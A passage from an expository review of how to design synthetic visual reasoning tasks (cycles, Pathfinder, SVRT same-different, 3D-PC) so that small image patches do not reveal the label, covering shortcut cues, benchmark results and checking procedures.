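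This suggests a simple check for a new task of this kind. Before training anything, a designer can generate a few thousand images from each class and compare the distributions of their Euler numbers. If the distributions differ, local counts carry information about the label. If they match, cues other than the Euler number may remain, because Vilfan's result covers all possible figures and a drawing program produces only some of them. The short segments in the closed-outline drawings were one such cue.

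*What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities* (Doroudi, 2025), a conference abstract for the Cognitive Science Society, applies the result about figures without holes to human vision. Doroudi argues that because perceptrons are so simple, whatever they can detect may be a lower bound on what people can detect without moving their eyes. If so, people should be able to learn to solve flat mazes at a glance, and to see at a glance how many objects an image contains, even when there are many.

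Doroudi calls these predictions counter-intuitive, and the abstract reports no experiment that tests them. They depend on human vision being able to add up local measurements very precisely. For example, a line 1,000 pixels long has an Euler number of 1, which is 1,000 pixels minus 999 adjacent pairs, so miscounting a single pair changes the answer. Minsky and Papert warned that noise could make such sharp thresholds hard to build.

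### How many patches does it take?

Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Sketch*, propose a measure that suits them. The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of patches that together give a certain amount of information about the label. For an image with patches $X_1, \dots, X_N$, a label $Y$ and a threshold $\alpha$, it is

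$$k^* = \min\{\,k : I(X_{i_1}, \dots, X_{i_k};\, Y) \ge \alpha \text{ for some choice of } k \text{ patches}\,\}$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the patches reduce uncertainty about the label. With two equally common classes, it ranges from 0 bits (the patches reveal nothing about the label) to 1 bit (they determine it). A cue that is right 90% of the time, with equally frequent errors in both classes, carries about 0.53 bits. One that is right 60% of the time carries only 0.03 bits, so a test with a threshold of 0.1 bits would miss it.

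Lotfi and colleagues conjecture that the difficulty of learning a task grows roughly as $N^{k^*}/\alpha$. Their conjecture builds on earlier work on text transformers and is supported by experiments.

A task can have a low globality degree even when its label depends on many patches. To demonstrate this, Lotfi and colleagues made images in which a handwritten digit points to one of six rows, each with four small photographs of cars or aeroplanes. In one version, the label indicates whether more than half the photographs in that row belong to the same class as the leftmost one. In the other, it indicates whether the number of photographs in that class is odd or even. Both labels depend on all four photographs.

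In the majority version, someone who sees only the first two photographs in the right row can be correct 75% of the time by guessing the more likely answer. If the two match, at least one of the other two has to match them, which happens in three cases out of four. If they differ, both of the others have to match the first, which happens in one case out of four. In the odd-or-even version, seeing three photographs doesn't help, because the fourth can always reverse the answer. A vision transformer with 86 million parameters learned the majority version but not the odd-or-even version, and larger ones also failed on the odd-or-even version.

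The definition fixes the positions of the patches in advance, so it understates the strength of a cue that can appear anywhere. Suppose every open drawing had a mark in one of 64 equally likely places, and no closed drawing had one. Any single place would carry only about 0.008 bits of information about whether the drawing was open, but a network that applied the same detector everywhere and added up the results would classify every drawing correctly. To rule out such cues, a designer has to set $\alpha$ very low or check totals over the whole image separately.

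### One cycle or two

Lotfi and colleagues designed their cycles task to have a high globality degree. Each image shows $2n$ dots on an invisible circle, joined by $2n$ straight lines. The lines form either one cycle through all the dots or two separate cycles of $n$ dots each, and the task is to say which. Every dot joins exactly two lines in both cases, so no path has an endpoint.

Seeing how any $n - 1$ of the dots connect to one another gives no information about the label. The shortest possible cycle has $n$ dots, so a smaller group contains only separate dots and open chains, which are equally common in both classes. Even $n$ dots help very little. When 12 dots form two cycles of six, only two of the 924 possible groups of six dots make up a complete cycle, so six dots chosen in advance would show a complete cycle in about 0.2% of the two-cycle images.

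Lotfi and colleagues trained transformers that divided each image into 196 patches. If a network needs six patches at once, $N^{k^*}$ is $196^6$, or about 57 trillion, compared with 196 for a task with one informative patch. These figures show how the difficulty scales, not how many training steps are needed.

The Euler number of the underlying graph does not distinguish the two classes either. It is the number of dots minus the number of lines, which is $2n - 2n = 0$ in both classes. It also equals the number of pieces minus the number of loops, which is $1 - 1$ for one cycle and $2 - 2$ for two.

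However, a network sees a picture of the graph, in which many lines cross. Each crossing acts like an extra dot that cuts two lines into four. If there are $c$ crossings, the picture's Euler number is

$$(2n + c) - (2n + 2c) = -c$$

Local counting can therefore give the number of crossings. If the program joins the dots at random, both classes have the same average number of crossings, because two lines that don't share a dot cross with probability 1/3 and both classes have equally many such pairs. But the distributions can still differ. With six dots, there are only 60 possible single cycles and 10 possible pairs of triangles, so it is practical to count the crossings in each.

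| Crossings | One cycle of six | Two cycles of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 30% |
| 1 | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% |
| 3 | 23.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 60% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 5% | 0% |

Answering "two cycles" for 0 or 4 crossings and "one cycle" otherwise would be right about 94% of the time, and it doesn't require following any lines. This works because triangles cannot cross themselves, and two triangles always cross each other an even number of times. With eight or more dots, each of the two cycles can also cross itself, so an odd number of crossings no longer shows that there is only one cycle.

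The rule doesn't contradict the claim about $n - 1$ dots, because it uses crossings from all over the image. But it does show that a high globality degree doesn't rule out strategies based on counting. The original definition for text addressed this by including how often each token occurs, along with the chosen tokens. Lotfi and colleagues left these counts out for images with large patches, though they note that small patches would require them.

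### Hiding parts of the image

Mutual information is hard to calculate for real photographs, so Lotfi and colleagues also compared tasks by experiment. They hid each patch with a fixed probability, in both training and testing, and measured how well a network could still learn. The network was a large vision transformer pretrained on pairs of images and captions. It still did well on ImageNet with 90% of the patches hidden, but it could no longer learn the cycles task with 12 dots once 30% were hidden.

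The ImageNet result is strong evidence that small parts of photographs are informative, because a network used them. The cycles result is weaker evidence for Lotfi and colleagues' interpretation that a network needs on average at least 70% of the patches to gain even minimal information about the label. A network can fail to learn from information that is there. For example, a transformer trained from scratch did not learn this task even when every patch was visible and the image contained the full answer.

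### Scores of multimodal models

Lotfi and colleagues also gave two of their tasks to three OpenAI models that take images and text as input. The models could reason in words but could not run code. In the second task, they had to say whether a path joins two marked cells in a maze. Each score below comes from 1,000 images and has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Chance is 50%.

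| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles, 6 dots | 61.9% | 68.9% | 63.4% |
| Cycles, 8 dots | 51.6% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| Cycles, 10 dots | 49.9% | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| Maze, 4 × 4 cells | 50.6% | 55.3% | 52.4% |
| Maze, 6 × 6 cells | 48.4% | 49.4% | 51.2% |

Including four solved examples in the prompt made no consistent difference. All three models beat chance with six dots, but this is no evidence that they followed the lines, since counting crossings could give a much higher score.

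These models are now well out of date, and the closest newer results are for mazes. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, tested models on finding the shortest path through mazes drawn as grids. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in April 2026, gave a correct shortest path, or correctly said there was none, for 96 of 100 mazes. For 99 of the mazes, it was right about whether the goal could be reached.

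With reasoning switched off, it solved only 15 mazes and was right about reachability in 74%. That is little better than always answering "yes", since 72% of the mazes in the full benchmark had a path. In their written reasoning, the models typically turned the picture into a grid of text and then searched it step by step. This fits Minsky and Papert's view that such problems are much easier to solve as a sequence of steps. These results don't show how newer models would do on the cycles task, where the tangled lines have no grid to copy.

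### The same question with different drawings

*Hiding Figures* describes asking Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for two drawings that a perceptron could not tell apart. They were to be based on the cover of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, which shows a single curve beside a double one. In the model's first attempt, one line ended at the centre of one figure and two lines ended at the centre of the other, so counting those ends was enough to tell the figures apart.

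The second attempt used only closed curves, and both figures had the same number of corners and the same total length. But the two loops lay side by side with a blank strip between them. In the third attempt, the loops wound around each other, and the figures differed only in how the outer ends of the spirals joined.

The question each time was whether there was one curve or two, which is defined over the whole image, but whether anyone had to trace a curve to answer it depended on the drawings. Even the last pair has a local solution if it is the whole dataset, because the outer ends join at the top and bottom in one figure and at the left and right in the other. A network trained on just these two images could always classify them correctly from one spot on the edge. To remove that cue, the designer would need many drawings in which each way of joining the ends occurs equally often with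 one curve and with two.

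## Making images whose small parts do not give the answer away

The designer of a drawing program can inspect every rule that produces the images, but some cues in photographs come from the camera, and people rarely notice them. Doersch, Gupta and Efros found one while trying to teach a network about objects without labels, in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015).

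### Lines and lens colours in photographs

Doersch and colleagues cut a patch 96 pixels wide out of a photograph, then cut a second patch from one of the eight positions around it. The network had to predict the second patch's position, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The researchers hoped that this would force the network to learn how objects are laid out. For example, someone who recognises a cat's eye in one patch and the tip of its ear in the other knows that the ear goes above.

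An easier task is to detect whether one patch of an image has been swapped for a patch from another photograph, but a network could do this by comparing lighting and colours. Taking both patches from the same photograph removes that cue.

Lines and textures that continue from one patch into the next can also give the answer away. If neighbouring patches touched, the network could match their edges as in a jigsaw puzzle, so Doersch and colleagues left a gap of 48 pixels, half the width of a patch. A long line can still cross the gap, and with fixed spacing its direction would predict exactly where it enters the next patch. They therefore also shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels in each direction, which can change the spacing between two patches by up to 14 pixels. This weakens the cue but doesn't remove it, because a horizontal line that appears in both patches still suggests that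 they lie side by side.

Even with these precautions, some photographs revealed the answer through chromatic aberration. A lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras one colour channel, usually green, comes out a little smaller than the other two. If the green channel is 0.2% smaller, an edge 500 pixels from the centre shifts by 1 pixel in that channel, and an edge 100 pixels from the centre shifts by 0.2 pixels. The shift leaves thin green and magenta fringes, whose width and direction show where in the photograph a patch came from. A network can use these fringes to locate both patches and work out their relative position without recognising anything in them.

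Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they checked which patches the network treated as similar. Some matches showed unrelated things but came from the same part of their photographs. To test the explanation, they trained another network to predict a patch's position from the patch alone. This network was not very accurate overall, but on the 10% of photographs where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. After they removed the green and magenta tint, the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321. This rise is better evidence than the comparison with guessing, because any predictor would look more accurate on the photographs where it did best.

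To remove the tint, they multiplied the red, green and blue values of each pixel by a matrix. With $a = (-1, 2, -1)$ as the direction from magenta to green, it is

$$B = I - \frac{a^{\mathsf T} a}{a\,a^{\mathsf T}} = \frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Pure green, (0, 1, 0), becomes grey, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and pure magenta, (1, 0, 1), becomes a lighter grey, (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). The fringes lose their colour, though slight differences in brightness remain. The method also keeps differences between red and blue, so it would not hide a fringe between those two colours. The network might use these traces to do better than guessing, but it could also use the patch's content, since sky is usually at the top of an image.

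Their other, more drastic method kept one colour channel at random in each patch and replaced the other two with faint noise, which left no second channel to compare. When Doersch and colleagues reused the network to find objects in photographs, it scored 45.7% with the first method and 46.3% with the second, against 39.8% for a network without this pretraining. Both versions changed the colours, so these scores don't show how much doing so helped. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) describes a gentler method, which separates colour from brightness and blurs only the colour. This hides the fringes but keeps sharp detail and some of the colour pattern.

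### Pathfinder: the same parts in both classes

A designer of computer-generated drawings can try to give both classes the same parts from the start. Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) did this for a task called Pathfinder in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*. Each 150-by-150-pixel image shows white dashed paths and two white circles on a black background. The task is to say whether the circles lie at the two ends of the same path.

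Every image contains two long paths with the same number of dashes. If the answer is "yes", the circles mark both ends of one path, and the other path has two loose ends. If the answer is "no", each path has one marked end and one loose end. Both classes therefore have two marked ends and two loose ones, and a circle looks the same from close up in either class. Distractor paths, each with a third as many dashes as a long path, bring the total to 150 dashes per image. For example, if the long paths have nine dashes each, there are 44 distractors of three.

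The paths grow one dash at a time. The program chooses the turn $\Delta\theta$ between one dash and the next with probability

$$P(\theta_i) = \frac{1}{Z}\max\big(\cos(c\,\Delta\theta),\, 0\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $c$ sets how stiff the path is. With $c = 1$ it can turn by up to 90° at each step, and with $c = 2$ by up to 45°. The program adds dashes to the two long paths in turn. If it finished one path first, the other would have to fit into the remaining space, and the two might end up with different shapes.

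The distance between the circles was harder to control. Two circles on the same path can't be further apart than the path is long, but circles on separate paths could be anywhere. Linsley and colleagues therefore started the two long paths at opposite points of an invisible circle, which kept them close together. This limits the difference in distance between the classes but doesn't guarantee that the distributions of distances match. *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (2023) describes a maze task that controls distance more directly, by placing the two marked points so that their straight-line distance does not differ between connected and unconnected mazes.

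### How different networks did on Pathfinder

Linsley and colleagues made three sets of a million images each, with long paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes. They trained 15 small feedforward networks, in which information passes through each layer once. Networks with one feature-extraction layer learned something on the 6-dash set but stayed at chance on the other two. Three-layer networks, except those with the smallest kernels, could handle 9 dashes but still did poorly with 14. Of the five-layer networks, only the one with the largest kernels (20 × 20) came close to solving the 14-dash set, and it learned slowly.

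Much larger feedforward networks could solve the task. Among ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers, only the one with 152 layers solved it. Three networks designed to label every pixel also succeeded on all three sets, but they had at least 200 times as many parameters as Linsley and colleagues' recurrent network.

This network, the hGRU, applies a single layer repeatedly. At each step, every unit exchanges information with units in a 15 × 15 neighbourhood, so information can spread further with more steps. With eight steps, the network's accuracy hardly fell as the paths got longer. It needed at least four steps for paths of 6 dashes, six steps for 9 dashes and eight steps for 14. A standard recurrent network with the same number of steps did worse.

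The single-layer networks work a little like a test for local cues. Their first two layers have kernels up to 7 and 20 pixels wide, so with ordinary convolutions at stride 1 the receptive field is at most 26 pixels wide. The final stage keeps only the strongest response in the image for each class. Chance accuracy on the two harder sets therefore suggests that no single small patch reveals the answer. But unlike a BagNet, these networks could not add up many weak cues from different places, so they might have missed such cues.

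ResNet-50 also shows why a model's failure is weak evidence about the images. It did not solve Pathfinder, even though its nominal receptive field is more than three times as wide as a Pathfinder image. A deeper network of the same family solved the task.

The number of steps the hGRU needs could reflect either activity spreading along the path or the distance between the circles. Longer paths tend to put the circles further apart, and a network would need more steps to combine information from two distant places even if it ignored the line between them. The maze study separates these explanations better. Its recurrent network classified 99% of mazes correctly, and the time it remained uncertain about connected mazes correlated at 0.84 with path length but only at 0.39 with straight-line distance.

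### Pathfinder as a sequence of 1,024 pixels

*Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) used Pathfinder to compare transformers designed to process long sequences efficiently. It presented each 32 × 32 pixel image row by row, as a sequence of 1,024 values. A pixel's neighbour to the right is one position away in the sequence, but the pixel directly below is 32 positions away, and the model gets no other information about the rows. A larger version, Path-X, uses images of 128 × 128 pixels, which give sequences of 16,384 values.

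The standard transformer scored 71.40% on Pathfinder and the best alternative scored 77.05%. Every model scored at chance on Path-X. To show that the tasks in the benchmark needed distant information, Tay and colleagues measured the average distance over which a transformer attended, and found that it was large. But this only shows how one model behaved, and that model got more than a quarter of the Pathfinder images wrong. They also measured distance along the sequence of pixels, so two vertically adjacent pixels count as 32 positions apart.

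Newer models then did much better. State-space models read the sequence while updating a summary of what came before:

$$x_n = A x_{n-1} + B u_n, \qquad y_n = C x_n$$

Here $u_n$ is the current input, $x_n$ is the summary and $y_n$ is the output. An input from $k$ positions back has weight $C A^k B$. If $A$ is the single number 0.9, an input from 10 positions back keeps 35% of its original weight, and one from 100 positions back keeps less than 0.003%. Values of $A$ closer to 1 preserve more of the distant inputs, but the design tends to favour nearby positions. S4, an early model of this type, scored 94.20% on Pathfinder, and MEGA, which adds a moving average to attention, scored 96.01%.

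Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, argue that a preference for nearby positions helped on the benchmark because most of it can be solved with short-range information. To test this, they trained six-layer convolutional networks on Pathfinder with kernels of different widths. The reach in the table below is the greatest distance a last-layer unit can cover in either direction along the sequence.

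| Kernel width | Reach after six layers | Accuracy on Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 positions | 51.80% |
| 7 | 18 positions | 51.42% |
| 11 | 30 positions | 51.56% |
| 21 | 60 positions | 52.01% |
| 31 | 90 positions | 51.20% |
| 61 | 180 positions | 72.28% |

On film reviews, which the benchmark presents letter by letter, a network with a kernel of width 5 scored 88.96%, close to MEGA's 90.43%. This strongly supports Miralles-González and colleagues' argument as it applies to text. On Pathfinder, every kernel up to width 31 left the network near chance, which does not support their argument. They themselves describe Pathfinder as the task that seems least reliant on very short-range information.

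The narrow kernels are also an odd test of local information in an image. With a reach of 12, a unit covers only 25 positions in a row, so it cannot combine a pixel with the one directly below it. Even with a reach of 90, it covers less than three rows above and below. The widest kernel covers more than five rows each way across the full width of the image, enough to contain many complete paths. Its score of 72.28% could come from following short or flat paths, so it doesn't show that small patches reveal the answer.

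A preference for nearby positions can help even when the answer depends on the whole path, because a network has to follow the path by repeatedly finding the next dash, and each of these steps is local. Zimerman and Wolf (2023) make this argument about sequences in general in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*. When they made a transformer's attention fade with distance and vary smoothly, its average score on the benchmark rose from about 55 to over 70.

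Training also matters a great deal. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) first trained a transformer to fill in hidden pixels in the Pathfinder training images, without using the labels. The transformer had rotary position codes, which help attention use the distance between positions, and its accuracy rose from 76.64% to 94.16%. Miralles-González and colleagues reached 96.28% without this first stage by including easier Pathfinder images in the training set. Without such measures, their transformer scored 67.09%. The low scores from 2020 therefore did not show that transformers could not do the task.

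Some of the difficulty comes from having to learn how the sequence of pixels divides into rows. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) notes that transformers do better when each pixel's position code has separate parts for row and column. Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*, found that state-space models can learn the rows on their own. In a model trained on small photographs, the kernels peaked 32 positions away, at the pixels just above, and shortening them to 32 positions did not reduce accuracy. They conclude that even the hardest tasks in the benchmark don't need the full length of the input. But this test used photographs, where local texture is often informative, so it doesn't show how much of a Pathfinder image a model needs.

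The best scores are now nearly perfect except on the largest images. Miralles-González and colleagues reported 97.26% on Pathfinder for a network with kernels as long as the whole sequence. Solozabal and colleagues listed a best score of 98.58% on Path-X in their comparison, and their own model reached 87.89% on images of 256 × 256 pixels. Scores remain far lower with other training settings. *Flexformer* (2026) reports 73.46% for a standard transformer, and *Naju* (2026) reports 71.1% to 73.8% for four recurrent models, three of them newer state-space models. A score in the low seventies may reflect the training settings as much as the model.

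Researchers still describe the task much as its designers did. *LapMerge* (2026), for example, states that the distractors make local cues uninformative. This is plausible for very small regions, given the task's design and the results with narrow kernels, but these scores don't rule out weak cues that a network could add up over larger patches.

### A procedure for designing and checking a new set

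The safest start is matched pairs, two images that differ only in what the question is about. For Pathfinder, a designer could draw the paths once and put the first circle at the end of one long path. The second circle would go at the other end of that path in one image and at an end of the second long path in the other. As with the closed-outline twins, any rule based only on the shared lines would score exactly 50%. The designer could also keep only drawings in which both places for the second circle are about equally far from the first, so that the distance between the circles doesn't give the answer away.

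Pairing images doesn't remove cues created by the change between them. If the second circle always marked the first dash drawn in one class and the last dash in the other, any difference between the two ends of a path would reveal the answer. The closed-outline twins had a similar problem, since they shared their flankers but only one twin had a short segment with a loose end.

The next step is to measure everything that could differ between the classes, such as the number of loose ends, the length of each segment and the total length of line. Colour can also give the answer away, because if every line in a tangle has its own colour, matching the colours at the ends is enough to see which ends belong together. The comparison should cover whole distributions, because two classes can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. If every open drawing had 20 segments, while half the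 closed ones had 10 and half had 30, both classes would average 20, but the number of segments would always give the answer.

Measurements can also reveal the label in combination. If one class had long thick lines and short thin ones, and the other had long thin lines and short thick ones, neither length nor thickness alone would reveal the label, but the two together would. Training a small classifier on all the measurements at once can catch this. The designer should measure the finished images, because discarding drawings that overlap or don't fit may change one class more than the other. Even a careful list will miss cues that nobody thought of. For example, Doersch and colleagues' precautions against continuing lines did not address the lens fringes.

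A model limited to small patches can find some of these unlisted cues. The designer trains BagNets with several patch sizes on the new set and checks whether any of them beats chance. The test set must be large enough to detect a weak cue. With two equally common classes and 10,000 test images, the standard error at chance is 0.5 percentage points, so a score of 52% is clear evidence of a leak. With 400 images, the standard error is 2.5 points, and a score of 52% could easily be due to chance. If only models with the largest patches beat chance, the designer should check whether those patches contain the whole figure, because the network may then be solving the task as intended.

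A BagNet can score at chance on a set that still contains local cues. It may have had too little training, and because it averages evidence, it can fail to detect cues that depend on whether a count is odd or even. It also applies the same weights to every patch, so it largely ignores where a cue appears and could fail to detect the position-based rule in the example with stars and moons. A second model given only one fixed part of the image at a time would be better at finding such a rule.

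Finally, the designer should test the trained network on images from a new program that keeps the task the same but draws the lines differently. Testing only on images like those in training can be misleading. In *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuned vision-language models did well on such images but failed on images outside the training range. When several types of network received the same small glimpses of each image, only nonlinear recurrent networks handled sequences longer than those in training.

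If accuracy falls on the new program's images, the network may have relied on a quirk of the old program, or it may be unfamiliar with the new lines. If accuracy holds up, the network may still rely on a quirk that both programs share. In Pathfinder, for example, the distractors are always a third as long as the marked paths, so a network could succeed by ignoring short paths. Such a network would fail if the distractors were full length, but a second program that kept the same ratio would not reveal this.

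## Testing a trained network on altered images

Researchers have argued for years over whether networks fail on redrawn images because they learned a shortcut or because the drawings are unfamiliar. Much of the argument concerns the seemingly simple task of judging whether two shapes in an image are identical.

Most of the images come from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems that Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. Each problem has two classes of image, drawn as closed black curves on a white background, and the task is to find the rule that separates them. In problem 1, a same-different problem, one class shows two identical shapes and the other shows two different shapes. In problem 9, a spatial problem, every image has three shapes, and the classes differ in whether the largest lies between the other two.

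### Small networks and the case for feedback

In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained nine networks with two, four or six convolutional layers on each problem. Even the best of the nine did worse on the same-different problems than on the spatial ones. In problem 20, where one shape has to be the mirror image of the other, no network got significantly above chance after a million training images, while people had needed about six examples.

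The 23 problems also differ in how many shapes they show, so the images themselves could have caused the difference. To rule this out, Ricci and colleagues made a new set of images, each with two labels and containing small square patterns of black and white pixels. One label recorded whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other, and the second recorded whether at least two were identical.

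A four-layer network was trained ten times for each combination of image size, pattern size and number of patterns, with 20 million images per run. With the spatial label, every run quickly approached 100% accuracy. With the same-different label, learning became harder as the images got larger, and more than half the runs on images wider than 60 pixels never did better than chance. Increasing the pattern size had no effect on learning.

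If the network had memorised individual patterns, larger ones should have been much harder for it, because a pattern 3 pixels wide can take 512 forms and one 7 pixels wide can take about 560 trillion. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the network instead learned "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one region of the image from another so that two identical patterns cancel out. Such a filter works for any pattern, but each relative position of the two patterns needs its own filter. Two patterns 4 pixels wide have about 1,400 possible relative positions in an image 30 pixels wide, and about 62,000 in one 180 pixels wide.

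Ricci and colleagues call this rote memorisation, which is a little misleading. A network with these filters could compare patterns it had never seen if their arrangement was familiar, but it should fail when familiar patterns are arranged in a new way. The experiment measured only how readily the networks learned, so it doesn't show whether they would have behaved this way.

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) argued in *Not-So-CLEVR*, the fuller version of the work, that the brain solves such tasks with the help of feedback, signals that travel from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Attention and perceptual grouping, for example, could separate the two objects before the brain compares them. In support, they found that a network learned the task easily when it received each object through a separate channel.

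### A deeper network, then redrawn shapes

Funke and colleagues repeated the SVRT experiment with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. With only 28,000 training images, it reached high accuracy on all 23 problems. When they cut the training set to 1,000 images, same-different problems remained harder, but they point out that people bring a lifetime of visual experience to their first SVRT problem. They conclude that feedback is not strictly necessary for these tasks. The separate-channel network had shown that one solution works, but not that it is the only one.

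They add that the two kinds of network are not sharply distinct, because any network with feedback that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a longer one without it. People may still rely on feedback. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components* reports that people's brain activity differs between sameness and spatial tasks, and interprets the difference as a sign that working memory and attention are involved. This evidence is about how people do the task and doesn't show whether a network has to do it the same way.

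Funke and colleagues changed both the network's depth and its pretraining, so their result doesn't show which mattered. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* credits depth, since ResNets exceed 99% accuracy on problem 1 while the shallower AlexNet stays at chance. But in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 6,400 similar images and it did not get above chance, so depth was not enough with so little data.

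The test images in Funke and colleagues' experiment came from the same program as the training images. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, therefore trained networks on problem 1 and tested them on nine redrawn versions of it. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen "same" image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "different" one:

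$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s_{\text{same}} > s_{\text{different}}\big)$$

An AUC of 0.5 is chance. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the AUC, so we don't need to fit a new threshold for each set. An AUC also tends to be higher than an accuracy, because it corresponds to choosing between two images, as people did with the closed outlines. Under the same standard model of such choices, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to about 82% accuracy on single images.

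| Redrawn set | Shapes | ResNet-50's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Irregular polygons | At least 0.8 |
| Regular | Regular polygons | At least 0.8 |
| Open | Irregular polygons with one side missing | At least 0.8 |
| Wider line | Lines two pixels wide instead of one | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Scrambled | "Different" pairs show a polygon and a cut-up copy of it | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Random colour | A new line colour in each image | 0.7 or below |
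| Filled | Solid black polygons | 0.7 or below |
| Lines | Two open squares joined into one bent line | 0.7 or below |
| Arrows | A line with one or two triangular heads | 0.7 or below |

The AUC was above 0.9 on new images from the original program. Networks with 18 to 152 layers generally did best on the sets that looked most like the training images. Puebla and Bowers conclude that the networks had not learned sameness as an abstract relation.

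The networks could have failed some of these tests because the drawings were unfamiliar, as could the closed-outline network when it was tested on new line colours. Puebla and Bowers therefore trained networks on nine of the ten sets and tested them on the tenth. Performance improved, but every network still did poorly on the lines and barely acceptably on the arrows.

These two sets differ from most of the others in how the two shapes in a "different" image are related, which has little to do with drawing style. In problem 1, the two shapes are unrelated, so a rough comparison is enough. In the lines set, the second shape consists of the same two open squares as the first, joined at the opposite sides, and in the arrows set, the heads point the other way. A network that checked whether both shapes had similar parts, but not how the parts fitted together, would do well on problem 1 and badly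 on these two sets. Puebla and Bowers' results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the shapes and the kind of difference changed together.

In the scrambled set, only "different" images contain a cut-up polygon, so a network trained on this set can find the answer from a single shape without comparing it with another. An altered set needs the same checks for local cues as a training set.

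### Training that generalises

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) used the same designs as Kim and colleagues, small networks with two, four and six convolutional layers. They trained them on problem 1 and its nine redrawn versions together. With ordinary training, the networks mostly stayed at chance, but one two-layer network scored 99% on the scrambled set. It would explain this if a broken outline gives the answer away. Gupta and colleagues suggest another reason, that shallow networks pick up straight, right-angled lines more easily.

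They then used the same images for meta-learning, which trains a network to learn well from a few examples. Each round has a small set of labelled images for practice and three more for testing, all drawn in one style. A copy of the network with weights $\theta$ takes a learning step on the practice images, and training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the copy's error on the test images:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{practice}}(\theta), \qquad \text{minimise } L_{\text{test}}(\theta')$$

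Here $L$ is the error and $\alpha$ is the size of the learning step. A rule that works only for the practice images does not reduce the second error, so this kind of training favours rules that also work on other images. The six-layer network became almost perfect on all ten sets. Gupta and colleagues also left each set out of training in turn, and accuracy on the omitted set was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten. The exceptions were the arrows, lines and scrambled sets, in which the "different" shapes share their parts.

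This is good evidence that small feedforward networks can learn sameness. It is less clear whether it shows that a trained network can handle new drawings without further training, because in each round the network practises on 4 to 10 labelled images before it answers. If the final test had the same form, the network got some retraining on the new style.

Tartaglini and colleagues had already found that a larger, pretrained network generalised well. They made four sets of images: outlines like those in SVRT, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of objects. They fine-tuned each network on one set and tested it on all four. The best was a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with their captions, using 400 million pairs. After fine-tuning on the outlines, it scored 97.7% on characters, 99.1% on coloured shapes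 and 96.7% on photographs.

The training set mattered a great deal. The same transformer fine-tuned on coloured shapes scored 100% on photographs but 50% on outlines, which have no colour or texture to compare. The scores are medians of five training runs, and one of the runs on outlines generalised much less well than the rest. An altered-image test therefore shows how one trained network behaves, and another with the same design and training images may behave differently.

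In all four sets, "same" objects matched pixel for pixel, so a network could have succeeded by comparing small patches. To test this, Tartaglini and colleagues rendered pairs of 3D objects on a table, with different rotations and lighting. The CLIP transformers scored 80–90% without further training. Pixel matching cannot explain these scores, but colour comparison might, at least in part, because the 16 objects differed in colour and texture as well as shape.

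### Can the camera see the ball?

Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2024) designed the benchmark in *The 3D-PC* with rival strategies in mind. It uses realistic 3D scenes reconstructed from videos of everyday objects, with a green camera and a red ball added. One task is to say which of the two is closer to the viewer. Another, VPT-basic (for "visual perspective taking"), is to say whether the ball is visible from the green camera's position. Both tasks use the same images, with the labels balanced across them.

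Linsley and colleagues compared 327 networks with people on two tasks, judging depth and judging what the camera could see (VPT-basic). People were right 74.7% of the time on depth and 86.8% on VPT-basic. For most of the networks, they first trained only a readout. Many of these networks came close to human accuracy on depth, but the best score on VPT-basic was 53.8%. After they fine-tuned 317 of the networks, almost all of those beat people on depth, and four matched them on VPT-basic.

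Those four models could have learned to trace the line of sight from the camera to the ball, as people probably do, or they could have learned which sizes and positions of the two objects usually go with "visible". To tell these strategies apart, Linsley and colleagues made a second test set, VPT-Strategy. The viewpoint stays fixed while the camera and ball move across the scene in small steps, passing behind an object in the middle. The ball goes from visible to hidden and back. An observer who traces the line of sight should change answers at the right moments, while one who goes by size and position will often change too early, too late or not at all.

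| Task | People | Best network, readout only | Best networks, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT-basic | 86.8% | 53.8% | Matched people |
| VPT-Strategy | 87% | – | 66% |

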